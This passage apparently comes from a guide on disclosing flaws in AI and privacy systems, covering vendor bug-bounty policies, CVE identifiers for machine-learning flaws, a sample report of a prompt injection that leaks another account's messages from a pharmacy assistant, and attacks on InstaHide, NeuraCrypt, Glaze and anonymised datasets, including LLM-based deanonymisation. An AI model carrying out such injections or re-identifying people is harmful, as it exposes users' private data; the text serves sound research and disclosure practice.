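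The most common reason for excluding a type of flaw, given by eight vendors, was that it had no demonstrable security impact. Seven called the behaviour expected, and five said such flaws could not be reproduced reliably. Four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem.

A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report about it. Piao and colleagues counted 115 companies that accepted vulnerability reports in general but did not address AI, and only seven that refused AI reports outright. One of the 115, the coding-assistant company Cursor, had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code.

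Policies also change quickly. Tripadvisor's policy was the first to mention AI, in December 2018, and it excluded the company's AI product. Asana began accepting prompt injections in 2020, but changes remained rare until 2023, when seven companies revised their terms on AI. At least twenty did so in 2024 and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. A rejection from 2023 is therefore a poor reason not to report a similar flaw today.

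Policies still cover few of the problems that reach the public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of reported incidents involving these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about them. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the 41%.

### A separate process for flaws

Cattell and colleagues proposed a process for problems like these, called coordinated flaw disclosure. The vendor would first publish a card for the whole system, describing its purpose, its measured performance and the known problems the vendor does not plan to fix within a year. A researcher would then submit inputs and outputs that appear to violate the card. The vendor would check whether the examples are real and show a violation. If it rejected the report, the researcher could appeal to an independent panel, which could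 also examine confidential data from the vendor.

Such reports need statistical evidence, for the same reason that a few missed messages don't prove a spam filter faulty. One of the proposal's sample cards is for a malware detector that misses 10% of malicious files. A researcher who submits 150 missed files has not shown that the card is wrong, because a customer who receives 1,500 malicious files should expect that many misses. If the detector misses 150 out of 1,000 files chosen at random, the evidence is strong. The card predicts 100 misses, with a standard deviation of

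√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5,

so the result is more than five standard deviations too high.

The vendor could also reject a report as based on a biased sample. In ordinary software disclosure, the researcher's only answer to a rejection is to go public, and readers then have to decide which of two interested parties to believe. A panel that had seen the vendor's data could settle whether the sample was biased.

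The main weakness of Cattell and colleagues' proposal is that vendors write the cards and can use them to narrow what counts as in scope. The proposal gives, as an example of an acceptable statement, that a language model has no protections and that prompt injections are therefore out of scope. To limit such exclusions, it would bring a use into scope once enough people had adopted it, whether or not the vendor had planned for it. This would work only if the vendor accepted the panel's authority and gave it data.

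According to Longpre and colleagues, an event at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 tested the process. Participants received model cards and submitted statistical reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. The process proved workable at an event organised for the purpose, but vendors have much less reason to cooperate with unsolicited reports.

### Identifiers for machine-learning flaws

Software vulnerabilities have a common numbering system, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, approved organisations assign the identifiers, which let different parties be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability. An identifier also affects what gets fixed. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues explain that when US federal rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take this to mean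 those in the national database, which lists only vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier.

Their paper is a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received these identifiers too. They concluded that the weakness in gradient descent qualified under the rules as written. But security teams find vulnerable systems by scanning for particular software versions, and a scan would not reveal which algorithm had trained a model.

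The usual severity score also worked poorly. It is based on a reasonable worst case, and an algorithm may end up anywhere, including in a car that an attacker could cause to crash. The weakness therefore scored 10 out of 10, which Spring and colleagues thought was probably unreasonable. Several of them and their colleagues at CERT/CC preferred to list such weaknesses as a category, as security specialists list "buffer overflow" as a type of programming error. Still, the team hoped that identifiers would encourage machine-learning researchers, who usually published without warning anyone, to talk to the people who run the affected systems.

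Later practice has mostly followed the preference for categories. Prompt injection now has its own entry in the standard catalogue of weaknesses, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, lists 32 vulnerabilities that refer to that entry. Vulnerability identifiers, however, apply to particular products. For example, one CIRCL record covers specified versions of GitLab, a tool for managing code, in which a prompt injection could expose a private discussion.

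The CVE Program formed a working group on AI in August 2024. According to the security company Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, the group's early view was that a prompt injection that only evades a detector should generally get no identifier, while one that exposes personal data could. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that by October 2025 the group had drafted guidance and thought that most problems arose in applications, not models. NVIDIA takes the same position, which suits its interests as a publisher of models. This position is sound where an application can contain the problem, but it leaves no identifier for a weakness that every application built on a model inherits.

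OpenAI can assign CVE identifiers for its own products, but its policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its content rules. It generally doesn't assign them to faults on its servers either. The attack that extracted part of its models would therefore probably not receive one, even though OpenAI changed its interface to hinder that attack. The lack of an identifier is weak evidence that a flaw is minor. Anthropic gained the same power over its own software and services in July 2026, according to Callahan. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* also gives AI companies a role in numbering vulnerabilities they discover in other suppliers' software, but it does not address flaws in their own models.

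### What to put in the report

A good report lets the vendor find the fault, reproduce it and judge its urgency without writing back for more information. The researchers who attacked the pharmacy's assistant might send the following.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Customer assistant on the pharmacy's website, version 4.2; we do not know which model it uses |
| Access route | Two ordinary customer accounts, through the website; we did not test the phone app |
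| Settings | Conversation memory on, which is the default |
| Date | 2–4 March 2026; session numbers attached |
| Trials and success rate | From account A, we asked for messages stored in account B. We received them in 21 of 60 attempts with memory on and 0 of 60 with it off |
| Harm shown | We read messages that we had planted in our own second account. We did not try to read any customer's messages |
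| Proposed fix | Check who owns a conversation before retrieving it. Until then, switch memory off |
| Other recipients | The pharmacy and the assistant's developer |
| Planned publication | 4 May 2026; not yet public |

The vendor can use the success rate to decide how many times to try the attack. It worked in 35% of attempts, so an engineer who tried it once would have a 65% chance of seeing nothing and might close the report. If attempts are independent, seven give a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once. With memory off, the attack failed in all 60 attempts, but its true success rate could still be about 5%. Switching memory off is therefore a sensible precaution, though it may not fully fix the vulnerability.

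The date and the session numbers let the vendor find the attempts in its logs, even if an update has since stopped the attack.

The entry on harm should separate what happened from what could happen. The researchers can add that the same request might expose a customer's prescriptions, if they make clear that they did not test this. They also need to check whether the vendor has special instructions, since at least one vendor requires reporters to disclose whether they used AI to write the report.

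### Silence, refusals and legal threats

Some vendors never answer reports. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues warned several makers of commercial language systems about an attack that used invisible characters, but received little response, and most of the makers did not fix the problem at the time. Of the policies that mention AI, 65% commit to a response time, compared with 31% of the others. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days.

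If a vendor misses its own deadline, researchers can try a second channel and then a coordinator, recording each date. They don't have to restart the notice period each time. They should also check what the vendor expects of them. OpenAI asks reporters not to publicise details while it works on a fix, and its policy sets no deadline for the fix, which is another reason to give the publication date in the first message.

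When a vendor rejects a report as out of scope, the researchers should ask which rule it applied and whether another team handles such problems. OpenAI, for instance, directs jailbreak reports to separate safety channels. If the vendor refuses to assign a CVE identifier, the researchers can challenge the refusal, and MITRE, which runs the numbering system, can assign one if the challenge is valid.

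Researchers may also worry about being sued or prosecuted. In a safe-harbour promise, a vendor commits not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. OpenAI's policy on identifiers has no such promise and refers reporters to a separate disclosure policy, so researchers need to read both.

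A vendor's promise doesn't bind its suppliers or a public prosecutor. The pharmacy could welcome the test, and the company that hosts the assistant could still object. The conditions can also be vague. Some policies require compliance with "all applicable laws" without naming any, which gives a researcher little idea of what is allowed.

Researchers can reduce the risk by saving a dated copy of the terms before they begin and using only their own accounts, as in the pharmacy example. If a threat arrives anyway, they should get legal advice before replying, and they can ask a coordinator to handle further contact. Anthropic's and CERT/CC's forms allow anonymous reports, but anonymity protects researchers only until they publish under their own names. If they give a hostile vendor no notice, as Transluce sometimes does, users will have no fix on the day of publication.

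A paper should report a refusal as a dated fact, with the vendor's reason:

> We reported the fault to the assistant's developer on 5 March 2026. On 19 March, the developer closed the report as out of scope because its policy excludes "unexpected chatbot responses". It did not tell us whether it had reproduced the leak. On 3 May, the attack still worked in 19 of 60 attempts.

The developer's refusal doesn't show how serious the leak is, so it would be wrong to write that the developer "refused to fix a critical vulnerability", or for the developer to cite the refusal as evidence that the leak is harmless. Vendors often exclude whole categories of reports without examining the individual case, and their reasons for accepting a report may have little to do with the public. Google, for example, justifies its interest in model extraction partly by the need to protect its intellectual property.

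A paper has to base its case for severity on its measurements and should include the vendor's objections beside them. The CVE Program similarly records both positions when a vulnerability is disputed. Some participants at its October 2025 board meeting defended this practice because it lets operators of affected systems decide what to do in their own circumstances.

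## Publishing attacks on privacy methods for released data

Repairing a method for encoding X-rays does not protect the X-rays that hospitals have already encoded and shared, because anyone who kept a copy can use an attack published years later. Such methods are therefore close to the unpatchable end of Carlini's scale, which is a reason to publish attacks on them at once.

Researchers who publish quickly have less time to work out with a method's designers what the attack shows. In the disputes over InstaHide, which encodes private images, and Glaze, which alters artists' pictures, the two sides agreed on many of the measurements but argued about what the designers had promised.

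### How InstaHide encodes a picture

InstaHide is meant to let several hospitals train a model together without revealing their images. Huang, Song and colleagues proposed it in *InstaHide* (2020) as a lightweight alternative to cryptography, which is slow, and to differential privacy, which reduces accuracy. They reported that a model trained on encoded CIFAR-10 images was about 90% accurate and that the encoding added less than 5% to the computation.

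The hospital first rescales its images so that pixel values lie between −1 and 1. To encode an image x₁, it picks a second private image x₂ and k − 2 pictures p from a large public collection such as ImageNet. It draws random weights λ that add up to 1 and computes

x̃ = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + … + λₖpₖ₋₂).

The part in brackets is a blend of k images. The mask σ is a random list of +1s and −1s, and ∘ multiplies each pixel value of the blend by its own entry in the mask. The hospital blends the labels of the two private images with the same weights as the images themselves. It encodes every image again on each training pass through the data.

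The designers conjectured that recovering an image would take about N^(k−2) steps, where N is the number of public pictures. With ten million public pictures and k = 6, that is 10²⁸ steps, far more than any attacker could carry out.

The random signs make the result look like coloured noise, but they leave the absolute value of every number exposed. *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020) shows this with five numbers. Multiplying the list (1, 3, −5, 7, −2) by the mask (−1, 1, 1, −1, −1) gives (−1, 3, −5, −7, 2). Anyone who receives this can drop the signs to get the absolute values, (1, 3, 5, 7, 2). Anyone who has the absolute values can toss a coin for each sign to get a list just like the encoded one. Because each list can be made from the other without knowing the original, they reveal the same information, and a photograph of a cat reduced to absolute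 values still clearly shows a cat.

InstaHide's designers acknowledge the equivalence in a footnote, which appears in a version of their paper revised after the attack. They prefer to describe the step as sign flips because that suits extensions they were planning. Carlini suspects that the flips were there for show, because they let the designers compare the method to the one-time pad, a cipher with a proof of security. Nobody outside the team can confirm the motive, but the equivalence matters because it means that the flips protect the data only by hiding the signs, and the blending has to provide the rest of the protection.

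### Two attacks on the challenge

The designers released a public challenge about four months after they first presented the method. It contained 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, 50 for each, with k = 6. Every encoding includes two private images, so each private image appears in about 100 encodings.

This repetition undercuts the conjecture. N^(k−2) is the work needed to identify the public pictures in one encoding, but an attacker with 100 encodings of the same X-ray doesn't need to identify any of those pictures. The X-ray is in all 100 encodings, while the public pictures change each time and largely average out. The designers had shown in their own paper that blending alone is insecure if an image occurs in several blends, and they relied on the random signs to prevent the attack.

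Carlini, Deng and colleagues describe their solution to the challenge in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*. They dropped the signs and trained a neural network to detect when two encodings share a private image, with 91% accuracy. They compared all the pairs and sorted the encodings into 100 groups, one for each private image. A second network, which compared each encoding with four members of a group, was right 96% of the time and corrected many of the mistakes. They recovered most of the blending weights from the labels. Finally, they searched for the 100 images that best explained all 5,000 encodings, treating the public pictures as random noise, and corrected the colours.

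Raising k helps this attack, although the designers thought it would make the method much stronger. The more public pictures go into a blend, the more their sum resembles the random noise that the attack assumes.

The second attack exploited the way the challenge's code generated InstaHide's random signs. The signs carry no information only if they are truly random, but the code used an ordinary random-number generator with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible starting values. The attackers tried them all, found the right one and undid the encoding. On the challenge's web page, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) call this an implementation bug that is not fundamental to InstaHide. That is fair, but so is Carlini's reply that there would have been no signs to recover if the designers had released absolute values.

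The two sides described the attacks as follows.

| | InstaHide's designers | The attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Main attack: time | 11 hours on powerful graphics processors (GPUs), 10 of them to train the first network | 2 GPU hours and 2 ordinary processor hours, plus 10 GPU hours of preparation |
| Main attack: cost | "Not yet a cost-effective attack in the intended settings" | Under $20 |
| Main attack: images | Vaguely correct, with large unclear areas and shifted colours | Nearly identical to the eye |
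| Random-number attack: time and cost | 120 processor hours | Roughly 100 processor hours, about $4 |
| Random-number attack: images | Perfect to the pixel | Original images recovered |

They agree on how long the attack takes but not on whether that is a long time. The designers had in mind cheap devices that need some protection from eavesdroppers. But a cost of twenty dollars for 100 medical images would deter almost no one who wanted them, and an attacker can reuse the trained network on another hospital's data.

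The disagreement about image quality comes at least partly from timing, since the designers were describing the draft they received in November. The challenge page lists two versions of the main attack from 4 December. The scores measure how closely each recovered picture resembles the nearer of the two private images in its encoding, where 1 means identical. One version scored 0.79, and the other, which added a final processing step, scored 0.90.

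The page also gives the average similarity to both private images, which was only 0.43 for the better version. This average is low because one recovered picture can't resemble two unrelated originals. Even the random-number attack, which scored 0.98 on the first measure, averaged only 0.47. Quoting only the 0.43 would make a close copy look like a failed recovery.

### The exchange of November and December 2020

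These dates come from Carlini's post, so they are one party's record. The attackers sent the designers a draft on 3 November, their random-number solution on 8 November and the code two days later. On 11 and 12 November, the designers published a reply and sent questions. On 18 November, the attackers asked about the status of their submission, and on 30 November they filed a bug report, but they heard nothing. Around the start of December, InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize, an award for work on major problems in information technology. The attackers submitted the main attack on 3 December and got an answer the next day.

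On 5 December, Carlini published the post, which called the award "a grave error" and complained that the designers had not withdrawn their entry. The next day, he added a note that they had now listed the submission. On 7 December, he added that the designers had told the prize committee about the attack and that the committee had made the award knowing about it, which removes any suggestion that the designers had hidden the attack. Carlini kept the original complaint with the dated correction beside it, so readers can see what changed.

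The designers replied that they had never meant InstaHide to be "a mission-critical encryption like RSA", a cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic. They said hospitals could train a model on public images first and then make only ten passes over their own, so each image would be encoded far fewer times. This approach gave 83% accuracy in a test on CIFAR-10, and the designers reported that the attackers had conceded their attack would probably fail against it. The designers also said that encoding a picture once, to have a finished model classify it, would be completely secure, and that in federated learning an attacker would normally see only gradients computed from the encodings.

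Carlini answered that InstaHide had made no refutable claim about privacy. The InstaHide paper called the method private without defining the word, so its designers could respond to any attack by saying they had meant something else. Its main theorem correctly shows that some set of images would be hard to recover, but it does not cover ordinary photographs, whereas a differential privacy guarantee applies to every dataset.

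Carlini was right that a definition was missing, but "no refutable claim" goes too far. The conjectured running time of N^(k−2) was refutable, and so was the challenge, as he acknowledged. His team refuted both for repeated encodings.

The point about RSA is harder to judge. Carlini wrote that the designers had never mentioned this limit before the attack. The revised paper includes it but also discusses the attack, so it doesn't show what readers had been told earlier. The abstract still says that InstaHide "encrypts" images with a "one-time secret key", and a hospital manager would take those words as a promise of strong protection.

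If designers don't define privacy, attackers have to choose a definition and explain the choice. Carlini and colleagues distinguished a stronger definition, under which an attacker can't tell which of two images went into an encoding, from a weaker one, under which the attacker can't recover the image. They tested InstaHide against the weaker definition, which they call arguably the least anyone could expect. This is a good choice for an attack paper, because a method that lets attackers recover the images will also fail any stricter definition.

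They also proved that any encoding useful for training must leak some information. If a model can learn to label encoded images, an attacker can use such models to tell encodings apart. The proof applies only to the stronger definition and leaves open whether some other encoding could prevent recovery.

### Testing the settings that the designers said were safe

In the final version of the attack paper, Carlini and colleagues tested the claim about single encodings. They encoded 100 CIFAR-10 images once each with k = 4, blending each private image with three public ones. They trained a network to guess the missing signs, then compared the result with every public image and subtracted the most similar one, repeating the comparison and subtraction twice more. They identified all three public images for 69% of the private images and at least two for 85%. When the network guessed the signs correctly,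 the subtractions left a nearly perfect copy of the private image.

The attacker's search grows only in proportion to the number of public pictures, so the "completely secure" claim is false when the attacker has the exact collection. But this test used only 9,900 public pictures, all from the same dataset as the private ones. The designers recommend cutting random patches out of a much larger collection, and the attack did not work on the challenge because they had not released its public images. A single encoding therefore seems safe only if the "public" pictures stay at least partly secret, or if some untested combination of a larger k and a larger collection defeats the attack.

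Neither experiment covered ten encodings per image or an attacker who sees only gradients. A paper should list such cases as untested even if the researchers expect the method to fail in them, because a hospital that used InstaHide in one of these ways needs to know that the evidence about its patients is incomplete.

### NeuraCrypt and the use of challenges

NeuraCrypt's designers made a claim that was much easier to test. In their challenge, the chance of matching at least s X-rays to their encodings by luck is about

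1 / s!,

where s! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to s. Ten correct pairs would happen by luck about once in 3.6 million attempts, so ten would have been enough to refute the claim. The 14,643 correct pairs therefore show how complete the failure was.

The attack took under six hours on one machine. NeuraCrypt cuts an image into patches, passes each one through the same secret network, adds a code for its position and shuffles the patches. The attackers began with a network that detected whether a patch and an encoding matched with at most 80% accuracy. By combining the results across patches, they could do the same for whole images with over 95% accuracy. That is still far too low for a list of 10,000 images, where even a test that is 99% accurate would raise about 100 false alarms for each true match. But the position codes leaked the order of the patches, which let the attackers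 improve the matches step by step.

Carlini and colleagues also recovered the secret network. They calculated that about 60 matched pairs contain enough information to determine all 30 million of its parameters. The recovery also affects data that hospitals have not yet released, because a hospital that kept using the same network would be encoding new X-rays with a key that somebody else had.

The attackers developed their method on ImageNet photographs and ran it on the X-rays only after the challenge was released, so they can't have tuned it to the challenge's images.

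Designers should release a challenge together with their privacy method, so that they and attackers agree on what counts as breaking it. The InstaHide challenge came out months after the method, and Carlini argues that until then nobody could have called the method insecure with any certainty. Designers should also say who will judge the entries and how soon. The attackers' first solution to the InstaHide challenge did not appear on the challenge page for about four weeks, and the method won a prize during that time.

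An unsolved challenge is weak evidence of privacy, because capable attackers may not have tried it. A solved challenge can also mislead, because the flaw may not be in the method itself. If the only successful attack on InstaHide had been the one on the random-number generator, the method might still have protected privacy with better code. Attackers who solve a challenge should therefore explain whether they exploited the method, its code or something peculiar to the challenge.

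### The dispute over Glaze

Glaze is a free tool from the University of Chicago that makes small changes to a picture before an artist posts it. The picture looks almost the same to people, but an image-generating model processes it as if it had a different style. For example, the model may treat a realistic charcoal portrait as an abstract painting. Someone who trains a model further on an artist's glazed pictures to imitate them should get images in the wrong style. Glaze protects style rather than personal facts, but it shares the weakness of InstaHide and NeuraCrypt, because artists can't alter copies that others have already downloaded.

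*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The most effective attack, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a protected picture and then enlarges it with a standard upscaling program, which removes the noise and most of the protection.

They imitated ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, using 18 pictures from each. Raters saw two imitations side by side, one based on protected pictures and one on unprotected pictures, and chose the better one. If the protection did nothing, raters would choose the imitation from protected pictures 50% of the time, and if it worked perfectly, almost never. With noisy upscaling, the median for the ten artists was about 40% or higher for each tool, which means the imitations were nearly as good as if the artist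 had used no protection. A reader could easily mistake this figure for the share of attacks that succeeded.

Glaze did poorly even without an attack. When Hönig and colleagues trained on glazed pictures with a standard script, raters preferred 30% of the results to imitations of unprotected art. They calculated that the original evaluation of Glaze implied a rate of at most 10%. Their script differed from the one used in that evaluation only in ordinary details, such as the software library and the settings, which an artist can't control.

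One limitation of the study is that the raters were paid online workers, because most of the artists the team approached did not want to take part in a study that exposed flaws in these tools. Protection also varied widely, and the best-protected artist was much safer than the median one. The word "reliably" in the title is consistent with this variation, but the abstract's claim that "all existing protections can be easily bypassed" is not, and that claim also extends beyond the three tools in the study.

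Hönig and colleagues notified the makers of all three tools before publishing. Carlini, a member of the team, says in his essay that they sent the Glaze group a draft to check for errors but did not wait for a patch. Giving developers a few days to check a draft can prevent a false alarm without delaying publication by 90 days.

### The Glaze team's objections

The Glaze team replied by thanking the attackers for testing the tool rigorously and disclosing the results responsibly. It confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and announced version 2.1, with changes to resist the attack.

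The team's technical objection was that the attack removes part of the original picture along with the protection. It found that faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures suffered most, so imitations of those styles would be poor. But it had tested its own version of the attack, and when the attackers shared their code, the team added an update acknowledging that this code produced better images. It still maintained that the effect varied widely between styles, which fits what Hönig and colleagues found.

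In 2023, another group attacked Glaze with a method called IMPRESS. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that the method had little effect on artists who were not famous enough to be in the model's original training data. Hönig and colleagues therefore reported results for historical and contemporary artists separately. Their attack, noisy upscaling, scored 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones, so the objection does not apply to it.

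The Glaze team also objected to what it took to be the paper's main message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. It compared Glaze to spam filters and virus scanners, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and wrote that artists would update the tool and glaze their pictures again. Hönig and colleagues had made the narrower claim that a tool that doesn't work may lead artists to post pictures they would otherwise have held back. If so, whether Glaze does more good than harm depends on how many artists would have posted anyway, and neither side offered data on that.

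An updated spam filter protects all the mail that arrives afterwards, but a newly glazed picture does not replace the copy that a forger saved last year. Hönig and colleagues needed only 18 pictures per artist to imitate a style, so artists who posted that many protected by a broken version may remain exposed, however carefully they protect their later work.

*Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, reports telling artists that it was not a permanent solution and that future attacks could defeat it. Glaze's explanatory page repeats the warning and adds that old pictures may become vulnerable. But the same page assures artists that smoothing, compressing or adding noise to a picture does not break Glaze. Hönig and colleagues found that adding noise significantly weakened the protection of the version they tested, so an artist who read only the assurance would have trusted the tool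 too much.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Anyone can run picture-protection tools such as Nightshade and Glaze, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used them to produce many altered pictures. They trained a model to recognise the alterations, then removed the alterations. The model detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade, which is meant to stop models from learning from an artist's work, and wrongly flagged no untreated ones. They report that the attack also works against Glaze, but the 99.98% figure is for detecting Nightshade and should not be cited for Glaze.

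People had by then downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster works. In its announcement, the university told artists that the tools "cannot reliably stop" AI models from training on their work. That wording does not rule out the cases in which the tools still help.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general image-editing models, given a simple text instruction, removed many kinds of protective alteration better than attacks designed for particular tools. These models keep improving, but the pictures artists have already posted keep the same protection. A protection that works today may therefore fail in a few years, even if no one develops an attack against it.

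Glaze has since reached version 2.2. According to its home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, version 2.1 resists "a new attack", but an artist who used version 1 would also need to know that the update does not strengthen the protection on pictures already online.

### Warning people who have already released data

A warning about a broken privacy method has two audiences. People who have not yet released anything can stop. Those who already have need to know that their data is exposed and that an update won't help. The InstaHide attackers could have sent hospitals a notice like this one:

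> We recommend that anyone who has shared repeated InstaHide encodings of their images assume that others can recover the originals, take down any encodings that are still online, and release no more. A new version of InstaHide cannot protect copies already downloaded. We recovered all 100 images in the public challenge, which contained 50 encodings of each (k = 6). We did not test ten encodings per image, or an attacker who sees only model updates.

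Taking the encodings down stops new people from getting them, though it will not recover existing copies. The hospital can also check its records to see which patients' images it encoded and how often, and then decide whether to tell those patients. It could have done neither if the notice had said only that InstaHide was insecure.

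## Testing anonymised data about real people

The researchers who attacked InstaHide could demonstrate their attack on a public challenge, without using any hospital's images. Researchers who test an anonymised dataset often have no such substitute for the real data. The most convincing way to show that patients in the dataset can be identified is to identify one, which intrudes on that patient's privacy even if the paper doesn't name them.

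Re-identification means restoring the name that was removed from a record. The attacker usually does this by linkage, taking facts about a named person from a news story or social-media profile and looking for records that match those facts.

### How a few facts single out one record

In August 2016, Australia's Department of Health published the medical and pharmaceutical bills of about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, going back to 1984. It had encrypted the ID numbers and shifted the dates at random by up to two weeks. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) describes how Teague searched the data for her own records.

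| Facts used so far | Records that fit |
|---|---|
| Woman with Teague's year of birth | 17,310 |
| Also gave birth in 2006 and 2011 | 59 |
| Also lives in Victoria | 23 |
| Also matches her children's exact birthdays, allowing for the two-week shift | 0 |

Teague was not in the sample. If she had been, only her record would have been left, because the last step eliminated all 23 strangers. None of these facts is unusual, and a short online biography might well include them all.

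Shifting the dates further would have reduced the risk of re-identification only slowly. More than 55,000 women in the sample had a unique combination of birth year and childbirth dates. With shifts of up to 90 days, which would ruin many studies of pregnancy, over 9,000 would still have had a unique combination.

### Unique records, candidate matches and confirmed identities

A record is unique if no other record in the dataset fits the same set of facts. It becomes a candidate match when those facts describe a named person. The match is confirmed only when someone who knows whose record it is, such as the person concerned or the organisation that holds the names, has checked it.

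Each of the 55,000 women has a unique record. Culnane and colleagues collected public information about well-known mothers, footballers and politicians to look for candidate matches. Seven of their 43 queries returned exactly one record.

Any of the seven could still be wrong, because the named person may be among the 90% of Australians left out of the sample, and the record may belong to somebody similar. If m people in the whole population fit the description, and each was equally likely to be sampled, the chance that a single matching record belongs to the named person is

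1 / m.

One of the seven matches rested on an operation in May. National billing statistics showed one such operation that month for a patient of the right sex, state and age group, and two in April whose dates could have shifted into May. At most three patients could therefore have fitted the record, so the match had at least a one in three chance of being right. For the other three matches based on operations, the chances were at least one in two, one in five and one in ten.

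Culnane and colleagues estimated that three or four of the seven matches were right, which is plausible because a 10% sample should contain about four of 43 people. The team also found a false match using the national statistics. It had been fairly confident that a record with a rare test belonged to a certain politician, until it saw that four men in his state and age group had taken the test at that time.

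In 2006, Netflix released 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 unnamed subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) found in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, singled out 99% of records if the attacker knew their dates to within 14 days. The researchers drew the eight ratings from the Netflix records to simulate what an attacker might know, so they had not identified 99% of Netflix users, though a journalist could easily report that they had.

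Narayanan and Shmatikov compared anonymised Netflix records with the public ratings of a few dozen IMDb users and found two very strong matches. The best record beat the runner-up by 28 standard deviations in one case and 15 in the other, while their method required only 1.5. They acknowledged that they had no "oracle" to confirm the matches, but they wrote in the abstract that they had "successfully identified" the records of known users. It would have been exact to write that they had found very strong matches for two IMDb users.

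In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) distinguishes demonstrated re-identifications from possible ones. Harvard and MIT had released data on students of their online platform edX after making it k-anonymous with k = 5, which means that every record shares its potentially identifying facts with at least four others. Cohen's abstract reports re-identifying three students through LinkedIn and describes thousands more only as "potentially vulnerable". Even three re-identifications are enough to challenge a claim that experts had made the data safe.

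### A bounty with known answers

Aircloak's product Diffix lets analysts request totals from a private database and adds random noise to the answers. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. It gave researchers access to five datasets through Diffix, along with complete copies of the datasets so that they could check their results. The terms, published by the German research institute MPI-SWS, set a budget of $15,000.

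Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' ID numbers and wanted to learn which loans had a certain status. Each query asked how many clients in a roughly random group had that status. The noise typically moved an answer by about four, which hides any one client, but every client appears in many groups. Let x_i be 1 if client i has the status and 0 if not, and let a_q be the noisy answer for group q. The attackers looked for the values of x that minimise

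Σ_q |a_q − Σ_{i in q} x_i|,

the total disagreement between the guessed values and the answers.

The researchers ran the attack on four ranges of ID numbers, using 3,500 queries for each, and correctly recovered the loan status of all 455 clients in those ranges. Aircloak verified the result. The attack matched loan statuses to ID numbers, which do not identify anybody to an outsider. An exact claim would therefore be that someone who knows the ID numbers can recover the loan statuses.

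Aircloak responded by forbidding calculations on columns that single out individuals. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) reports that another team used the pick-up locations of taxi rides to get around this restriction in a second bounty, and recovered passengers' payment methods with over 95% accuracy. Aircloak restricted the queries again. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a simpler later version, lists Cohen and Nissim's attack as one that succeeded against a predecessor.

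Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, tested a different attack on Diffix, using synthetic data and datasets that were already public. They sent Diffix's designers the manuscript before posting it. The designers acknowledged the attack but called it impractical because its assumptions rarely held in the data they had examined. Gadotti and colleagues then built a second attack that checks whether its assumptions hold, and it correctly inferred a secret attribute for 87% to 97% of people across four datasets. This answers the objection for those datasets, although the attacker had to know 6 to 40 other facts about each person.

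### Interviews traced by language models

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used language models with web search to look for the publications that scientists described. In 24 interviews that mentioned published work, the models returned seven matches at the highest confidence. Li compared each transcript with the publication and accepted six of the matches.

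These six matches are to publications. A match to a thesis points to one author, but a paper may have several, and Li claims to have uniquely identified the interviewee only "in some cases". *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as six recovered identities.

Lermen and colleagues also ran their own search on 33 of the scientists. Their system named 11 people. The researchers rejected two whose careers contradicted the transcript and judged the other nine correct. They caution that the exact accuracy "cannot be fully verified", but write in the abstract that the system can re-identify participants "at high precision".

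Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews. The first pass produced 124 high-confidence candidates, but 60 of these were the published dataset itself and three were businesses. They repeated the searches and kept a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 interviews. They call these matches "verified", though they explain that they have no true identities to compare them with. Repetition filters out one-off guesses, but a model can make the same mistake four times, so "consistent candidate matches" would be a better name.

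Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release, attached a few examples, and proposed taking the data down and asking participants for consent again. By Li's account, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Li points out that the script for the general workforce had promised that answers "won't be personally attributed to you". People can agree to have their words published without agreeing to be named, and outsiders can't tell what participants understood because the full consent process is not public.

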